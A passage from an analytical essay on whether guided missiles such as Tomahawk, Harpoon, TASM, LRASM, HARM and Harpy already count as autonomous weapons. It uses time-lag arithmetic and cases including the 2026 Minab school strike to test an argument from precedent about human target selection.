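A cruise missile is in effect a small pilotless aircraft that carries a warhead and crashes into its target. When a navy fires one at a building, people have chosen that specific target before launch, which is not the case for a ship that sets off a mine. The missile then flies to the building by itself, sometimes for more than an hour.

### From a city to a single building

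Germany launched the first V-1 flying bombs at London on 13 June 1944. A compass and gyroscopes held each one on course, and a device that measured air pressure kept it at the right height. A small propeller on the nose turned as the V-1 flew, and after a number of turns the launch crew had set, a mechanism tipped it into a dive. At about 640 kilometres an hour, a flight of 200 kilometres took 19 minutes.

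The propeller measured distance through the air, not over the ground. A tailwind 5 metres per second stronger than the crew had allowed for carried the V-1 about 5.6 kilometres too far in those 19 minutes. Early V-1s fell within a circle about 31 kilometres across, which later improvements reduced to about 11 kilometres. A crew could therefore expect to hit nothing smaller than a city, and V-1s killed about 6,000 people in Britain.

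V-1 launch crews could not see where their missiles fell. Germany relied on agents in Britain who were secretly working for the British and whose reports were meant to make the Germans think they were firing too far. Some V-1s carried radio transmitters, and their signals showed that the missiles were falling short. The German commander trusted the agents and decided that the transmitters were faulty.

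Planners aim the American Tomahawk at a chosen point on a particular building. The US Navy first fired it in combat in January 1991, against Iraq. It flies low, at about 880 kilometres an hour, and public sources usually put its typical miss at around 10 metres.

The Tomahawk is good evidence for premise 1, the claim that states have accepted weapons with long lags. The United States has used it in many wars, and the protests that followed were mostly about the choice of target or the war itself rather than the missile flying unattended. A 1987 treaty made the United States and the Soviet Union give up ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, but its purpose was to reduce the nuclear threat in Europe, and it did not cover missiles on ships and aircraft.

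### How the missile keeps to its route

Before launch, people plan the route and load it into the missile. In flight, the missile estimates its position by measuring its own accelerations and turns and adding them up. Small errors accumulate, so a system that drifts by one kilometre an hour would miss a building by a wide margin at the end of a long flight. The Tomahawk can correct this drift in three ways.

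Terrain matching uses the shape of the ground. A radar measures the missile's height above the ground, and an air-pressure sensor gives its height above sea level. Subtracting the first from the second gives the height of the ground itself. The missile's computer takes a series of these heights, h₁ to hₙ, and compares it with the heights m₁ to mₙ along each possible track on a stored map. For each track it works out the average difference:

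D = (|h₁ − m₁| + |h₂ − m₂| + … + |hₙ − mₙ|) / n

The missile is most likely to be on the track with the smallest D, the average difference between the track's heights and the measured ones. Suppose the missile measures ground heights of 40, 55, 90 and 70 metres. A track with heights of 42, 54, 88 and 71 metres gives a D of 1.5 metres, while one with 60, 60, 65 and 80 metres gives 15, so the computer picks the first. Over flat desert every track gives nearly the same D, so planners have to send the missile over hills instead.

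Closer to the target, the missile uses image matching, which works in a similar way. A camera photographs the ground below, and the computer finds where the picture best fits a stored one. Satellite navigation, which the Navy added in the 1990s, gives the missile's position almost anywhere and made routes much quicker to plan. An enemy can jam it, so the older methods remain useful as a backup.

All three methods determine the missile's position, but none checks what the target building is used for. If someone paints a football pitch in a barracks yard, the camera's picture matches the stored one slightly less well, but nothing in the missile treats the pitch as a sign that children may be there.

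### Flight time and the age of the information

A Tomahawk fired from 1,200 kilometres away at 880 kilometres an hour takes about 82 minutes to arrive. A target building will still be in the same place, since its speed v in r = v × T is zero, but a person who walks away from it at launch can be 6.9 kilometres away when the missile arrives, and a lorry driving at 10 metres per second can be 49 kilometres away.

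In August 1998, the United States fired Tomahawk cruise missiles at camps in Afghanistan where it hoped to kill Osama bin Laden. Most of the missiles hit their intended targets, but the CIA's director concluded that they had probably missed bin Laden by a few hours, according to the 9/11 Commission.

A building stays put, but its use can change between the last check and the missile's arrival. That period is the age of the information at launch plus the flight time. If, for illustration, one building in 100 changes use each year, the chance that a given building changes use during an 82-minute flight is about one in 640,000. If the last check was ten years before launch, the chance that the building's use has already changed is about 9.5 per cent. In a list of 1,000 such targets, about 95 would have changed use before launch. The true rate of change is unknown, but ten years is about 64,000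 times as long as 82 minutes, so at any plausible rate the age of the information matters far more than the flight time.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of an American and Israeli air campaign against Iran, missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern town of Minab. The school stood beside a naval compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces. The Los Angeles Times article *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) reported that two Tomahawks killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. Its account of the causes comes from unnamed officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation.

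Another count, by UN investigators, put the dead at 157 (*U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*, Shalev 2026). Iranian state media gave a higher figure, 168 children and 14 teachers, cited in *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence* (Cohen, Bordeaux and Mezzofiore 2026), a CNN report on the military's preliminary findings.

The missiles seem to have hit where planners aimed them. Human Rights Watch (2026) found that munitions directly struck at least eight structures across the compound, including the school. Several structures had small round entry holes, which the organisation took as a sign of accurate guided weapons rather than strays. The UN investigators also concluded that the school was the "intended point of impact" (quoted in Truthout's *UN Inquiry Finds US Strike on Minab, Iran, That Killed 123 Children*).

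Signs that the site had changed were available long before the strike.

| Date | Evidence about the site | Time before the strike | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | School and base share one compound | About 13 years | Cohen and colleagues |
| February to September 2016 | New wall and separate street entrance; two watchtowers gone | More than 9 years | Human Rights Watch |
| By August 2017 | Football pitch marked out in the courtyard | About 8½ years | Human Rights Watch |
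| 2019 | US analyst records changes in a system not connected to the main targeting database | About 7 years | Los Angeles Times |
| December 2025 | Dozens of people in the courtyard, apparently playing | Under 3 months | Cohen and colleagues |

Planners could have cut A from years to weeks by using the last of these images. The main database still listed the school as an IRGC facility. CNN's sources said that the Pentagon's targeting software displayed warnings that some records needed rechecking, but that commanders set the warnings aside to save time (Aydogan 2026, *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran*). Analysts had updated the records of mobile and more threatening targets first and left many fixed sites until later. That order makes sense if the worry is that a target will have moved, but it leaves the fixed sites with the oldest information about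 who is using them.

The attack plan also left little time for checking. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that Maven, a software system that combines intelligence for planning strikes, had cut the work on target lists from hours to minutes. Some staff expected Maven to flag outdated information. Palantir, which makes Maven, replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. The command's team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and nobody on it reviewed the site. It is unclear whether a review would have caught the mistake.

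The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* relays a New York Times finding that the planners used satellite images about seven years old, which did not show the school. However, images from 2017 and 2018 already show the wall and the pitch, so either the planners' images were older than those or someone misread them.

The UN investigators gave a different account, saying that the United States had relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, according to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. If so, the planners were partly aiming at a person, who could have left during the missile's flight. The Pentagon's own report might settle the question, but in October 2026 officials planned to withhold it until after the November elections, according to the same newspaper's *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school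 strike past November midterms*. The United States had not publicly accepted responsibility.

If the old record was the cause, a missile with no flight time would still have hit the school. But fewer children might have been inside if the strike had come an hour later. News of the first attacks that morning appeared online before 10 a.m., and the school called parents to collect their children. Human Rights Watch found the building intact in a satellite image from 10:23, and local media put the strike at about 10:45, before many families had arrived.

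The legal duty to take precautions applies to checking information as well as to the flight. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026), a statement issued after the first reports of American responsibility, treats the use of outdated intelligence as a failure to take all feasible precautions. The UN investigators went further and found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. They concluded that the planners knew of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building and were therefore reckless.

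An earlier mistake shows even more clearly that the flight time need not matter. On 7 May 1999 an American bomber dropped satellite-guided bombs on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. The bombs fell for about a minute at most and hit their intended target. Intelligence officers had mistaken the building for a Yugoslav arms agency a few hundred metres away, and the databases meant to catch such errors still listed the embassy at an address it had left in 1996. One officer had doubted the location beforehand, but his warnings did not stop the raid.

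### Changing the target during the flight

Early Tomahawks could not be called back. A version that entered service in 2004 has a two-way satellite link that lets operators switch it to another target stored before launch or send it new coordinates. They can also make it circle while they decide, and receive a picture from its camera. A later version can attack ships.

Updating the target's position in flight helps a lot when the target is moving. If an operator does this ten minutes before impact, the relevant time lag, T, falls from 82 minutes to ten. A lorry driving at 10 metres per second can then be at most 6 kilometres from its last known position instead of 49, so the area it could be in is about 67 times smaller.

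The history of the Tomahawk, like that of wire-guided torpedoes, supports Scharre's view that armed forces prefer weapons that stay in contact with a person. For years the US Navy used Tomahawks that it could not recall after launch, and it later paid for a version that it could recall.

A data link shortens only the part of the gap that comes after launch. At Minab, operators with a working link could have diverted the missiles until shortly before impact, but only if someone had told them that the building was a school. The analyst's note had been in a separate system since 2019. Retargeting can also add risk, because unless planners have checked the alternative target in advance, someone has to judge it in the few minutes before the missile runs out of fuel or time.

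### Whether a missile that flies itself is autonomous

A Tomahawk can fly for over an hour, correct its own course and strike without a further order. Some people conclude that it is already an autonomous weapon and that states accepted such weapons decades ago.

Scharre replies that calling a machine autonomous means little until one says which task it performs alone. A cruise missile finds its own way along a route, but a person has chosen its target. By the same test, an armed drone that loses contact with its operators is semi-autonomous if it may then attack only fixed targets that a person has already selected. It is autonomous if it may hunt for other targets, even if the flight lasts no longer and the loss of contact is the same.

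This answer fits the Pentagon's definition and seems right about the missile. It also makes the Tomahawk less useful to supporters of the argument from precedent. States accepted a missile that steers itself towards a building people have picked, but that is little evidence of whether they would accept one that picks its own target. Like the artillery shell, the Tomahawk supports premise 1 but provides no evidence for premise 2, the claim that machine selection is only a difference of degree.

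The objection is that the human choice may be badly out of date. Scharre's test depends on who chose the target, and at Minab people did, at least formally. But they seem to have approved a database entry that software had helped put on a target list, without knowing that the site was now a school. It would be odd to say that this choice gave them meaningful control over the attack.

The objection does not show that the missile is autonomous, because a person still chooses the target, however old the information is. A Tomahawk flies to the same coordinates whether the record is a day old or ten years old. Against a moving target, though, a weapon whose information is too old has to search or miss. Minab does show that human selection of the target is not enough for meaningful human control, and a supporter of autonomous weapons can fairly point out that human selection failed to protect the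 children there.

A critic can answer that weapons which search for their own targets also depend on people's records, since someone has to decide where they may search and what they should look for. Naming the building in advance also lets someone else look it up and object before launch, as long as the objection reaches the person who gives the order. Nobody can check an individual target this way if the weapon finds it only after launch.

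## Anti-ship missiles that search for the ship

A Tomahawk fired at a building needs only the building's coordinates, but a ship can move while the missile is in flight. A crew firing at a ship beyond the horizon knows only where the ship was last sighted, so the missile has to find it again at the end of the flight.

### How the search area grows

A warship at 30 knots travels 1.9 kilometres in two minutes, so it could be anywhere inside a circle of that radius (r = v × T), an area of about 11 square kilometres. After 30 minutes it can be 27.8 kilometres away, and the circle covers about 2,400 square kilometres. The area grows with the square of the lag, so a lag 15 times as long makes the area 225 times as large.

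The first report of the ship's position is also inexact. An article on firing over the horizon, the U.S. Naval Institute's *OTH Targeting* (1985), adds this error, e, to the radius:

r = e + v × T

In the article's example, a group of American ships hears of an enemy 1,000 nautical miles away, and the reported position may be wrong by as much as 100 nautical miles. If the enemy steams at 30 knots for the next two hours, it could be anywhere within 160 nautical miles (296 kilometres) of the reported position, an area more than two and a half times the original.

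The size of the circle matters because other ships may be inside it. The table leaves out e and, for illustration, assumes one other ship per 500 square kilometres. The true figure is much lower in mid-ocean and much higher in a strait.

| Time since the last sighting | How far a 30-knot ship can go | Area | Other ships inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 1.9 km | 11 km² | 0.02 |
| 6.3 minutes (a Harpoon flying 60 nautical miles) | 5.9 km | 110 km² | 0.2 |
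| 30 minutes (a Tomahawk flying about 240 nautical miles) | 27.8 km | 2,400 km² | 5 |
| 90 minutes (the same Tomahawk, with an hour-old report) | 83.3 km | 21,800 km² | 44 |

A crew that knows the ship's course and speed can aim ahead of it and set the missile to search a smaller area, but this fails if the ship turns.

People can also pick the wrong ship. According to the Naval Institute article, during the hunt for the German battleship Bismarck in 1941, British crews mistook a US Coast Guard cutter for the Bismarck's escort and trained their guns on it. They identified it at the last moment and held their fire. A crew that has already launched a missile it can't recall has no way to correct such a mistake.

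### Harpoon and the bearing-only launch

In 1967 Egyptian patrol boats sank the Israeli destroyer Eilat with anti-ship missiles. The US Navy responded by developing Harpoon, which entered service in 1977. The Applied Physics Laboratory helped to develop the missile. *Fifty Years of Strike Warfare Research at the Applied Physics Laboratory*, a history by laboratory staff Hatch, Luber and Walker, calls Harpoon a "launch and leave" weapon. Before launch the crew chooses an aim point and a type of search. The missile flies there close to the water, switches on its radar seeker near the target, locks on to a ship and steers into it.

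CSIS, a Washington research institute, gives Harpoon's speed as about 292 metres per second. A flight of 60 nautical miles therefore takes a little over six minutes, and a 30-knot ship can travel 5.9 kilometres in that time. If the launch crew knows the target's distance and direction, it can keep the seeker off until the missile is close, so that the acquisition basket covers only a small area of sea.

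Sometimes the crew knows a ship's direction but not its distance. This can happen when a submarine's sonar picks up the ship's engines or a receiver picks up its radar. In a bearing-only launch, the crew fires the missile in that direction, with the seeker on from early in the flight, and the missile attacks a ship that the seeker finds on the way. A seeker that covers a strip 20 kilometres wide sweeps 400 square kilometres if it is on for the last 20 kilometres of the flight, and 1,800 if it is on for 90. In the longer search, a ferry halfway to the warship would come within the seeker's reach first.

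When the Tomahawk was new, The Submarine Review, a journal for American submariners, described how a submarine could fire one at a ship without knowing how far away the ship was. A watcher on the coast sees an enemy cruiser leave port at high speed, heading north-west. A day later, underwater listening stations report the direction of a fast warship that could be the cruiser. Two days after that, a submarine in the area hears a large, fast warship, and its captain fires along a line that allows for the target's movement. The journal expected the missile, with its seeker on for the whole flight, to have a good chance of hitting the cruiser at 60, 120 or even 180 miles.

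The captain has a particular cruiser in mind, but he has never seen it, and the three reports might concern different ships. The missile will also cross up to 180 miles of sea that nobody has checked. The journal recognised that the missile might hit the wrong ship and that this could cause political damage. It argued that a headquarters on shore, with more information, should normally control such a shot, rather than the submarine captain alone.

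Lipton places Harpoon among the weapons with "limited autonomy", the term Scharre used for homing munitions. The label fits a shot at a tracked ship well enough, but a long bearing-only shot less well, because the crew chooses a bearing and the missile selects which ship along it to hit.

Harpoon is strong evidence for premise 1, that states have accepted such weapons. CSIS lists 32 countries that operate it, including Iran and Israel. This doesn't show that all of them have accepted bearing-only shots in busy waters, since a navy can own the missile but forbid its crews to fire it that way near merchant ships.

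### The Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile

In the early 1980s the US Navy introduced an anti-ship version of the Tomahawk, usually called TASM. Its guidance system was derived from Harpoon's, but it flew about four times as far. Naval Gazing's *Tomahawk Part 2* (2020), a hobby historian's account that draws mostly on the naval writer Norman Friedman, puts its effective range at about 250 nautical miles. It had fuel for 450 but needed the other 200 or so to fly a search pattern at the end. Work described this missile's search, which covered the area a ship could have reached since launch.

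No American ship had a sensor that could find a target 250 nautical miles away, or a way to update the missile in flight. The Navy combined reports from satellites, patrol aircraft and radio direction-finders to track shipping, and estimated each ship's movement between reports. According to Naval Gazing, data took several hours to get from the sensor to the firing ship in the early 1970s, but this delay later fell to less than an hour in most cases. As the table shows, an hour's delay before a half-hour flight still makes the search area nine times as large as it would be with no delay.

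The designers also gave TASM a receiver for radar signals typical of the intended target, so that it would be less likely to attack the first ship it found. This worked only if the target had its radar on. A radar signal can show a ship's class but does not necessarily distinguish the cruiser a commander has chosen from a sister ship 20 kilometres away.

Hatch and colleagues describe the Outlaw Shark exercises, in which the Navy simulated TASM launches in the Mediterranean with a ground station in Naples, a surface ship and a submarine. They conclude that the exercises showed such targeting was feasible, though they were not neutral, because their laboratory had taken part in the work. The Navy built the method into its ships' control systems, which chose a search pattern and calculated the probability of success before launch.

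*Issues Affecting the Navy's Antiship Cruise Missile Programs* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors at GAO, was less favorable. It said the Navy's own evaluation of tests and exercises in 1978 had found its ability to detect, identify and target ships over the horizon "seriously limited". Identification was among the weakest parts. The report also criticized the tests for having no specific criteria for success, taking place in a structured environment and depending heavily on the chosen scenario. Outlaw Shark could therefore have shown that the method was possible without showing that it would work in a war.

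Naval Gazing gives figures from a simulation in the 1980s, though without a separate source for them.

| Result | Missiles | Share of 139 fired |
|---|---|---|
| Hit the intended target | 17 | 12% |
| Hit another enemy ship | 53 | 38% |
| Hit a neutral ship | 8 | 6% |
| Hit none of these | 61 | 44% |

The Navy had wanted 90 per cent of the missiles to hit the intended target. Half hit an enemy ship, which would count as success for a commander content to sink any of them. But for each missile that hit the intended ship, more than three hit a different enemy ship, so the missile's search, rather than the commander's choice, usually determined which ship it struck. About one hit in ten was on a neutral ship.

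The Navy withdrew TASM in 1994, according to Seaforces Online's *RGM-109 Tomahawk UGM TLAM*, and had the missiles converted for use against land targets. Scharre offers an explanation, which he marks as anecdotal, from Navy officers who told him that nobody properly understood how to use the missile because ships had no good way of finding out where to send it. He adds that with such information TASM would have been a homing missile instead of one that searches a wide area and destroys what it finds.

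Documents from the time support the practical part of this account. GAO had identified the targeting problem before the missile entered service, and also noted that nobody had officially approved the need for it. A later history from the U.S. Naval Institute also attributes the missile's short life to targeting. The fleet at the time could not identify and target ships several hundred miles away, and a fast ship could travel a long way during the flight of a subsonic missile. Naval Gazing also cites the end of the Cold War, which removed the Soviet fleet as a likely target.

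In these accounts, the Navy gave up TASM for reasons other than an objection to a machine selecting a ship, so critics of autonomous weapons cannot cite the withdrawal as a moral judgement. The missile is also a weak precedent for supporters, because it served for only about a decade, no navy is known to have fired one in war, and its operators had trouble working out how to use it.

### Shortening the search

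The Soviet Navy handled the same problem by having aircraft find the target and send updates to the missile after launch. American submariners rejected this method because the radio contact it required could reveal the submarine's position.

The 1985 article proposed that an unmanned aircraft should search the circle before anyone fired. Officers in a second aircraft would examine the radar pictures, choose the most likely contacts and send the unmanned aircraft down for a closer look. A ship would launch a Tomahawk only after that. This took hours in the article's timetable, but people would have seen the target and any neutral ships near it.

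The data link on later Tomahawks can also guide them to ships. In one of two tests in January 2015, the destroyer USS Kidd fired a Tomahawk. A surveillance aircraft tracked a moving ship and sent its position to a control centre in California, which passed it on to the missile in flight. The missile hit the ship, according to C4ISRNET's *Networking enables Tomahawk to hit moving target* (2015). The Navy later began developing the Maritime Strike Tomahawk, which has an anti-ship capability, as part of a wider modernisation described by DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing.

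An update two minutes before arrival cuts the area where a 30-knot ship could be from 2,400 square kilometres to 11. The smaller figure is the same however far the missile has flown. If an enemy jams the link, the area starts growing again.

### Three merchant ships

On 25 May 1982, during the Falklands War, two Argentine naval jets fired two Exocet missiles at a group of British ships. An Exocet, like a Harpoon, switches on its own radar near the end of its flight. The warships fired chaff, clouds of metallic strips that produce a false radar echo. The missiles instead hit the Atlantic Conveyor, a container ship that was carrying helicopters and stores and had no decoys of its own. Twelve men died, and the ship sank a few days later.

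In the usual British account, the missiles were heading for a frigate, were diverted by its chaff, flew through the cloud and then locked on to the container ship Atlantic Conveyor beyond it. Nobody can confirm this from the missiles, and the pilots had fired at radar contacts they could not identify by eye. The Atlantic Conveyor may have been on the pilots' screens from the start. It was carrying military equipment for the landing force, so Argentina had hit a lawful and valuable target, whichever ship the pilots had meant to hit. If a neutral freighter had been in the same place, the missiles would probably have hit it too.

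On 12 December 1988, during an exercise off Hawaii, an American F/A-18 from the carrier USS Constellation fired a Harpoon with no explosive warhead at an old hulk. The missile instead struck the Jag Vivek, an Indian freighter, and killed a crewman. According to Deseret News' *Navy missile accidentally hits Indian merchant ship, killing 1* (1988), the Navy said the pilot had fired close enough to the freighter's path for the missile's seeker to home on the freighter instead of the hulk.

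The Navy and the ship's captain disagreed about why the freighter was there. The Los Angeles Times' *Freighter in Restricted Waters When Hit by Missile, Navy Says* (1988) reported that the Navy's standard practice was to check the area for ships and aircraft before firing, and that it had warned four days earlier that the range would be in use. The captain said staff at the range had given him a course to steer and told him, 40 minutes before the impact, that he was clear of the danger area. The Navy promised to investigate.

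At 15 knots, a freighter travels 18.5 kilometres in 40 minutes, but less than three kilometres in the five or six minutes a Harpoon takes to fly its maximum distance. If the captain was right, the age of the range's information about the ship mattered more than the missile's flight time, as at Minab. The pilot had fired from beyond visual range of both vessels. He had chosen the hulk as his target, and the Navy had closed thousands of square miles of ocean to keep other ships away, but neither precaution protected a freighter within the missile's reach.

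The third ship, a Cambodian-registered merchant ship called the Moonlight, was hit during a real attack. On the evening of 14 July 2006, during Israel's war with Hezbollah in Lebanon, crews on the Lebanese coast fired at least two C-802 missiles, a radar-guided Chinese design. One hit the Israeli corvette INS Hanit about 16 kilometres offshore and killed four sailors. Another hit the Moonlight much further out. An Israeli admiral said that the Moonlight was 60 kilometres from the coast, that it sank, and that rescuers picked up its 12 Egyptian crew, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Sailor killed, three missing as Hizbullah, helped by Iran, fires missile*.

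Accounts differ on why the second missile went so far. An article from the U.S. Naval Institute (2006), which misdates the attack to 21 July, suggests the crew fired it high to distract the Hanit's defences. Globes (2006) reports that an Israeli inquiry found both missiles had been meant for the Hanit. Carlson, in *Attack on INS Hanit!*, an analysis from a publisher of naval wargames, also rejects the distraction theory, because a C-802 cruises at 20 or 30 metres and cannot stay high after its initial climb. He thinks the missile was still descending when it passed over the Hanit. In his account, the corvette was barely beyond the weapon's minimum range of 15 kilometres, so the seeker had no time to detect it.

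Carlson's explanation fits the missile's design better, though he had no access to data from the missile. At about 290 metres per second, the missile would have reached the Hanit in 55 seconds. If the Moonlight was 60 kilometres out and roughly in line, the missile flew for another two and a half minutes before hitting it. According to Israeli sources that Carlson cites, coastal radars had given the launch crew the Hanit's position, so they fired at a known ship with a lag of less than a minute. When the missile missed, its seeker was still active and could home in on any ship.

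The Hague convention of 1907 addressed this danger for torpedoes by requiring them to become harmless once they miss their mark, but it does not mention missiles. The San Remo Manual only tells navies to follow the general rules on distinguishing targets when they use missiles, including those that fly beyond the horizon. A missile that crashed into the sea soon after passing its aim point would not have hit the Moonlight. But it would also be less likely to find a target that had moved, which is one reason to let a seeker keep searching.

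Carlson also argues that the missile that hit the Hanit homed on a large crane at its stern, which probably reflected radar more strongly than the rest of the ship. The Israelis had built the corvette to reflect little radar. If seekers tend to detect strong echoes first, such warships are harder to find than ordinary freighters, and a simple seeker with both in its search area may well lock onto the freighter.

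### LRASM and the ship within the group

A seeker that recognises its target could avoid some of these mistakes. The American Long Range Anti-Ship Missile (LRASM), developed by Lockheed Martin with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has sensors and software to do this. gCaptain's *The Wartime Secretary of the Navy*, an article in the shipping press, says LRASM is meant to find "specific targets within groups of ships", and contrasts it with anti-ship Tomahawks, which lack this ability.

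The dispute over LRASM began with a test off California in 2013. The New York Times reported in 2014 that a bomber's crew directed the missile for the first half of its flight, and that it then lost contact as planned, picked one of three ships and hit it. Mark Gubrud, a physicist who campaigns against autonomous weapons, argued that a missile searching for an enemy fleet this way was outside human control. The Pentagon replied that LRASM was only semi-autonomous and that people were involved enough in its targeting. DARPA and Lockheed Martin declined to explain how the missile chose among ships, because the method was secret.

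The two sides may be describing the same behaviour. If an officer has seen three ships, decided to attack the largest and loaded its description, the missile carries out his choice more accurately than a Harpoon could. If he has loaded the description of a type of cruiser and sent the missile to a stretch of sea where one might be, he has chosen a target class. The software could be identical in both cases, so even full disclosure of how it works would not show which case a given attack resembled. The orders and the age of the reports would be better evidence.

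Even with better recognition, a large search area raises the risk of a false match. Suppose a seeker wrongly accepts one other ship in 100 and examines every ship in the circle. With the traffic assumed earlier, the chance of at least one false match is about 0.02 per cent after two minutes, 5 per cent after 30 minutes and 35 per cent after 90 minutes. The risk is lower if the missile finds the right ship before it has examined them all, and higher if the enemy disguises its ships.

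The US Air Force put LRASM into service on its B-1B bombers in 2018, and the Navy did the same on its F/A-18 fighters in 2019. In 2025 both services were still buying it, and the Navy was testing it on the F-35. The long dispute over its classification has not kept it out of service. This is some evidence that the United States accepts the missile, though the Pentagon describes it as attacking targets that people have selected.

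### From one ship to any ship of a kind

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, treats searching as part of selecting a target. The working definition in its *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016) covers any weapon that can search for, detect, identify, track or select targets and attack them without human intervention. The American test is whether an operator has selected the particular target or group. A Harpoon fired at a tracked frigate easily passes that test, although its seeker searches for the ship in the last part of the flight.

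A more useful dividing line is the number of other ships the missile could attack by mistake, meaning those within its reach that its seeker would accept as targets. If a commander has good reason to expect that number to be close to zero, he is firing at a known ship. If he expects it to be one or more, he is in effect firing at any ship of that kind in the area, even if he has a particular one in mind. A commander with no report of a particular ship has chosen a target class from the start.

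The time before the change depends on how crowded the water is. N can stay near zero for an hour in an empty ocean but exceed one within two minutes in a crowded strait. A commander can also estimate N wrongly, as the Navy did off Hawaii, where closing the area should have made N zero.

This is the best evidence so far for premise 2 of the argument from precedent, the claim that selecting targets differs only in degree from what older weapons do. The same missile can home on a chosen ship or search for any ship that fits, and the shift from one to the other can be gradual as the report of the ship's position gets older. But acceptance of Harpoon does not automatically extend to missiles that search much larger areas. In the time a Harpoon takes to fly 60 nautical miles, a fast ship could move anywhere within an area of about 110 square kilometres. For a TASM fired on an hour-old report, that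 area was about 200 times as large, and the US Navy gave up the missile.

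## Fire-and-forget missiles against radars and vehicles

Air forces attack aircraft, radars and tanks with fire-and-forget missiles. A missile has a fair chance of finding a warship again because the ship stays on the surface and rarely exceeds 30 knots. Aircraft, however, move much faster, radar crews can hide by switching off their radars, and tanks share roads with civilian traffic.

### Choosing an aircraft from a screen

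Scharre describes an air-to-air shot in which the pilot chooses target aircraft that she knows only as data on a screen, and relies on tactics to keep other aircraft out of the missile's acquisition basket. He considers homing almost necessary against targets that can climb and dive as well as turn.

An airliner or a cruising fighter covers about 250 metres per second. If the missile flies for a minute before its seeker switches on, the aircraft can be 15 kilometres from its position at launch (r = v × T). A 30-knot ship takes 16 minutes to go that far. Aircraft cannot turn around instantly and airliners mostly keep to known routes, which narrows the area where the aircraft could be. Some missiles, including the American AIM-120, can also take updates from the launching aircraft until their own radar takes over, which shortens T.

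The ICRC lists the AIM-120 among existing weapons with some autonomy in selecting and attacking targets, because the missile's own radar determines what it hits. Scharre thinks a person has already selected the target by deciding which aircraft to attack.

How much the pilot decides depends partly on the aircraft's software. Saxon (2016) interviewed Denny Traas, a colonel at the Dutch defence ministry, for *Autonomous Weapon Systems, Human Dignity and International Law*. In an F-16, the pilot must combine readings from several sensors to judge whether an approaching aircraft is hostile. In the newer F-35, software combines them and presents its best answer. "Whether it's correct or not, I don't know," Traas said, but at least the pilot would not have to spend time on it. Saxon concludes that the line between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons is becoming hard to identify because the pilot's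 actual role in the choice varies so much.

When software labels a contact, the pilot can still decide not to fire, an option no missile can give her. But if she nearly always accepts the label, she is exercising little judgment, much like the officers at Minab who approved an old database entry.

Pilots can also misidentify targets they have seen themselves. On 14 April 1994, two American F-15s shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing 26 people. The pilots had flown past the helicopters and mistaken them for Iraqi ones. Their missiles hit the aircraft they had selected, so keeping other aircraft out of the acquisition basket would not have prevented the deaths.

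### Four minutes or nearly three hours

A radar has to transmit to detect anything, and an anti-radar missile steers towards the transmission. Aircraft crews normally fire one such missile, the American HARM (High-speed Anti-Radiation Missile), at a radar they have detected or at a place where they expect one to switch on.

The Israeli Harpy also homes on radar transmissions, but it is a loitering munition, which flies a search pattern until it finds something to attack. Troops launch it from a ground vehicle toward an area where they believe there are enemy radars. It dives into any radar that fits its settings. If it finds none, it cannot return for another flight. In 2014 Scharre named it as one of at least two weapons that select and attack targets with lethal force on their own, and reported that Israel had sold it to Turkey, South Korea, India and China.

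*An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Scharre and Horowitz, 2015) compares the two weapons' flight times by dividing maximum range by top speed. The last row of the table is an illustration that assumes a crew switches on its radar at random moments, once an hour on average, so the chance of at least one transmission in T hours is 1 − e^(−T).

| | HARM | Harpy |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum range | 90 km | 500 km |
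| Top speed | Over 1,200 km/h | 185 km/h |
| Time in the air | About 4.5 minutes | At least 2.7 hours |
| Chance that the radar switches on during the flight | 7% | 93% |

The Harpy figure is somewhat too high, because the weapon spends part of its flight reaching the area. The HARM figure is too low for most real shots, since crews usually wait until a radar is already transmitting. Still, the difference explains why a military would want a Harpy. An air defence crew can outlast a HARM by keeping its radar off for five minutes, but to outlast a Harpy it would have to go three hours without radar coverage.

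If the search area contains a second radar that nobody had in mind, and it fits the Harpy's settings and stands beside a clinic, it too has a 93 per cent chance of switching on while the Harpy is in the air. A HARM crew that knows which site it is attacking can check beforehand what is next to it. The people who launch a Harpy would have to check every place in the search area where a radar might be. They can make this manageable by choosing an area where few people live. It also helps that few civilians own anything that transmits like an air defence radar.

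### Whether intention can mark the boundary

Scharre claims that the seekers in the HARM and the Harpy may work in the same way. The Harpy stays in the air longer and probably has a wider field of view, which gives it a different purpose. Its crew decides to destroy any radars of a certain kind that turn up, rather than a particular radar as the HARM's crew does.

Scharre and Horowitz also argue that firing a homing missile without a target in mind wastes it, because the missile soon runs out of fuel if it finds no target when its seeker switches on. On this view, armed forces do not need a rule against sending HARMs out to hunt for targets, because the missile would be useless for that.

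Nobody outside the crew can inspect its intentions, but a missile's endurance is easier to check. Anyone can work out from a HARM's published range and speed that it cannot patrol for hours. Flight time therefore limits what the crew could have intended, and within that limit the orders they were given are the best evidence of what they meant to attack.

The harder case for Scharre is a HARM fired at a radar that is not yet transmitting. If reconnaissance has found the radar and the crew expects it to switch on, the crew has still selected a particular target. If the crew thinks only that some radar nearby will probably switch on, it has selected a small area and a target class, as a Harpy's crew does. The change from one case to the other is gradual, as it was for anti-ship missiles, which gives some support to premise 2, the claim that machine selection differs only in degree. But the difference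 in degree is large, since a Harpy stays in the air about 36 times as long as a HARM.

Scharre and Horowitz reject the argument that any missile with a seeker already selects its own targets. If it did, they write, autonomous weapons would have existed for nearly three-quarters of a century and the debate would be "a lot of fuss for nothing". They therefore define autonomous weapons more narrowly. A supporter of the argument from precedent could accept the same reasoning but conclude that autonomous weapons have existed for that long and the debate is unnecessary. The history of use cannot settle this disagreement, because it is about what counts as selecting a target.

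### A missile reported near Sofia

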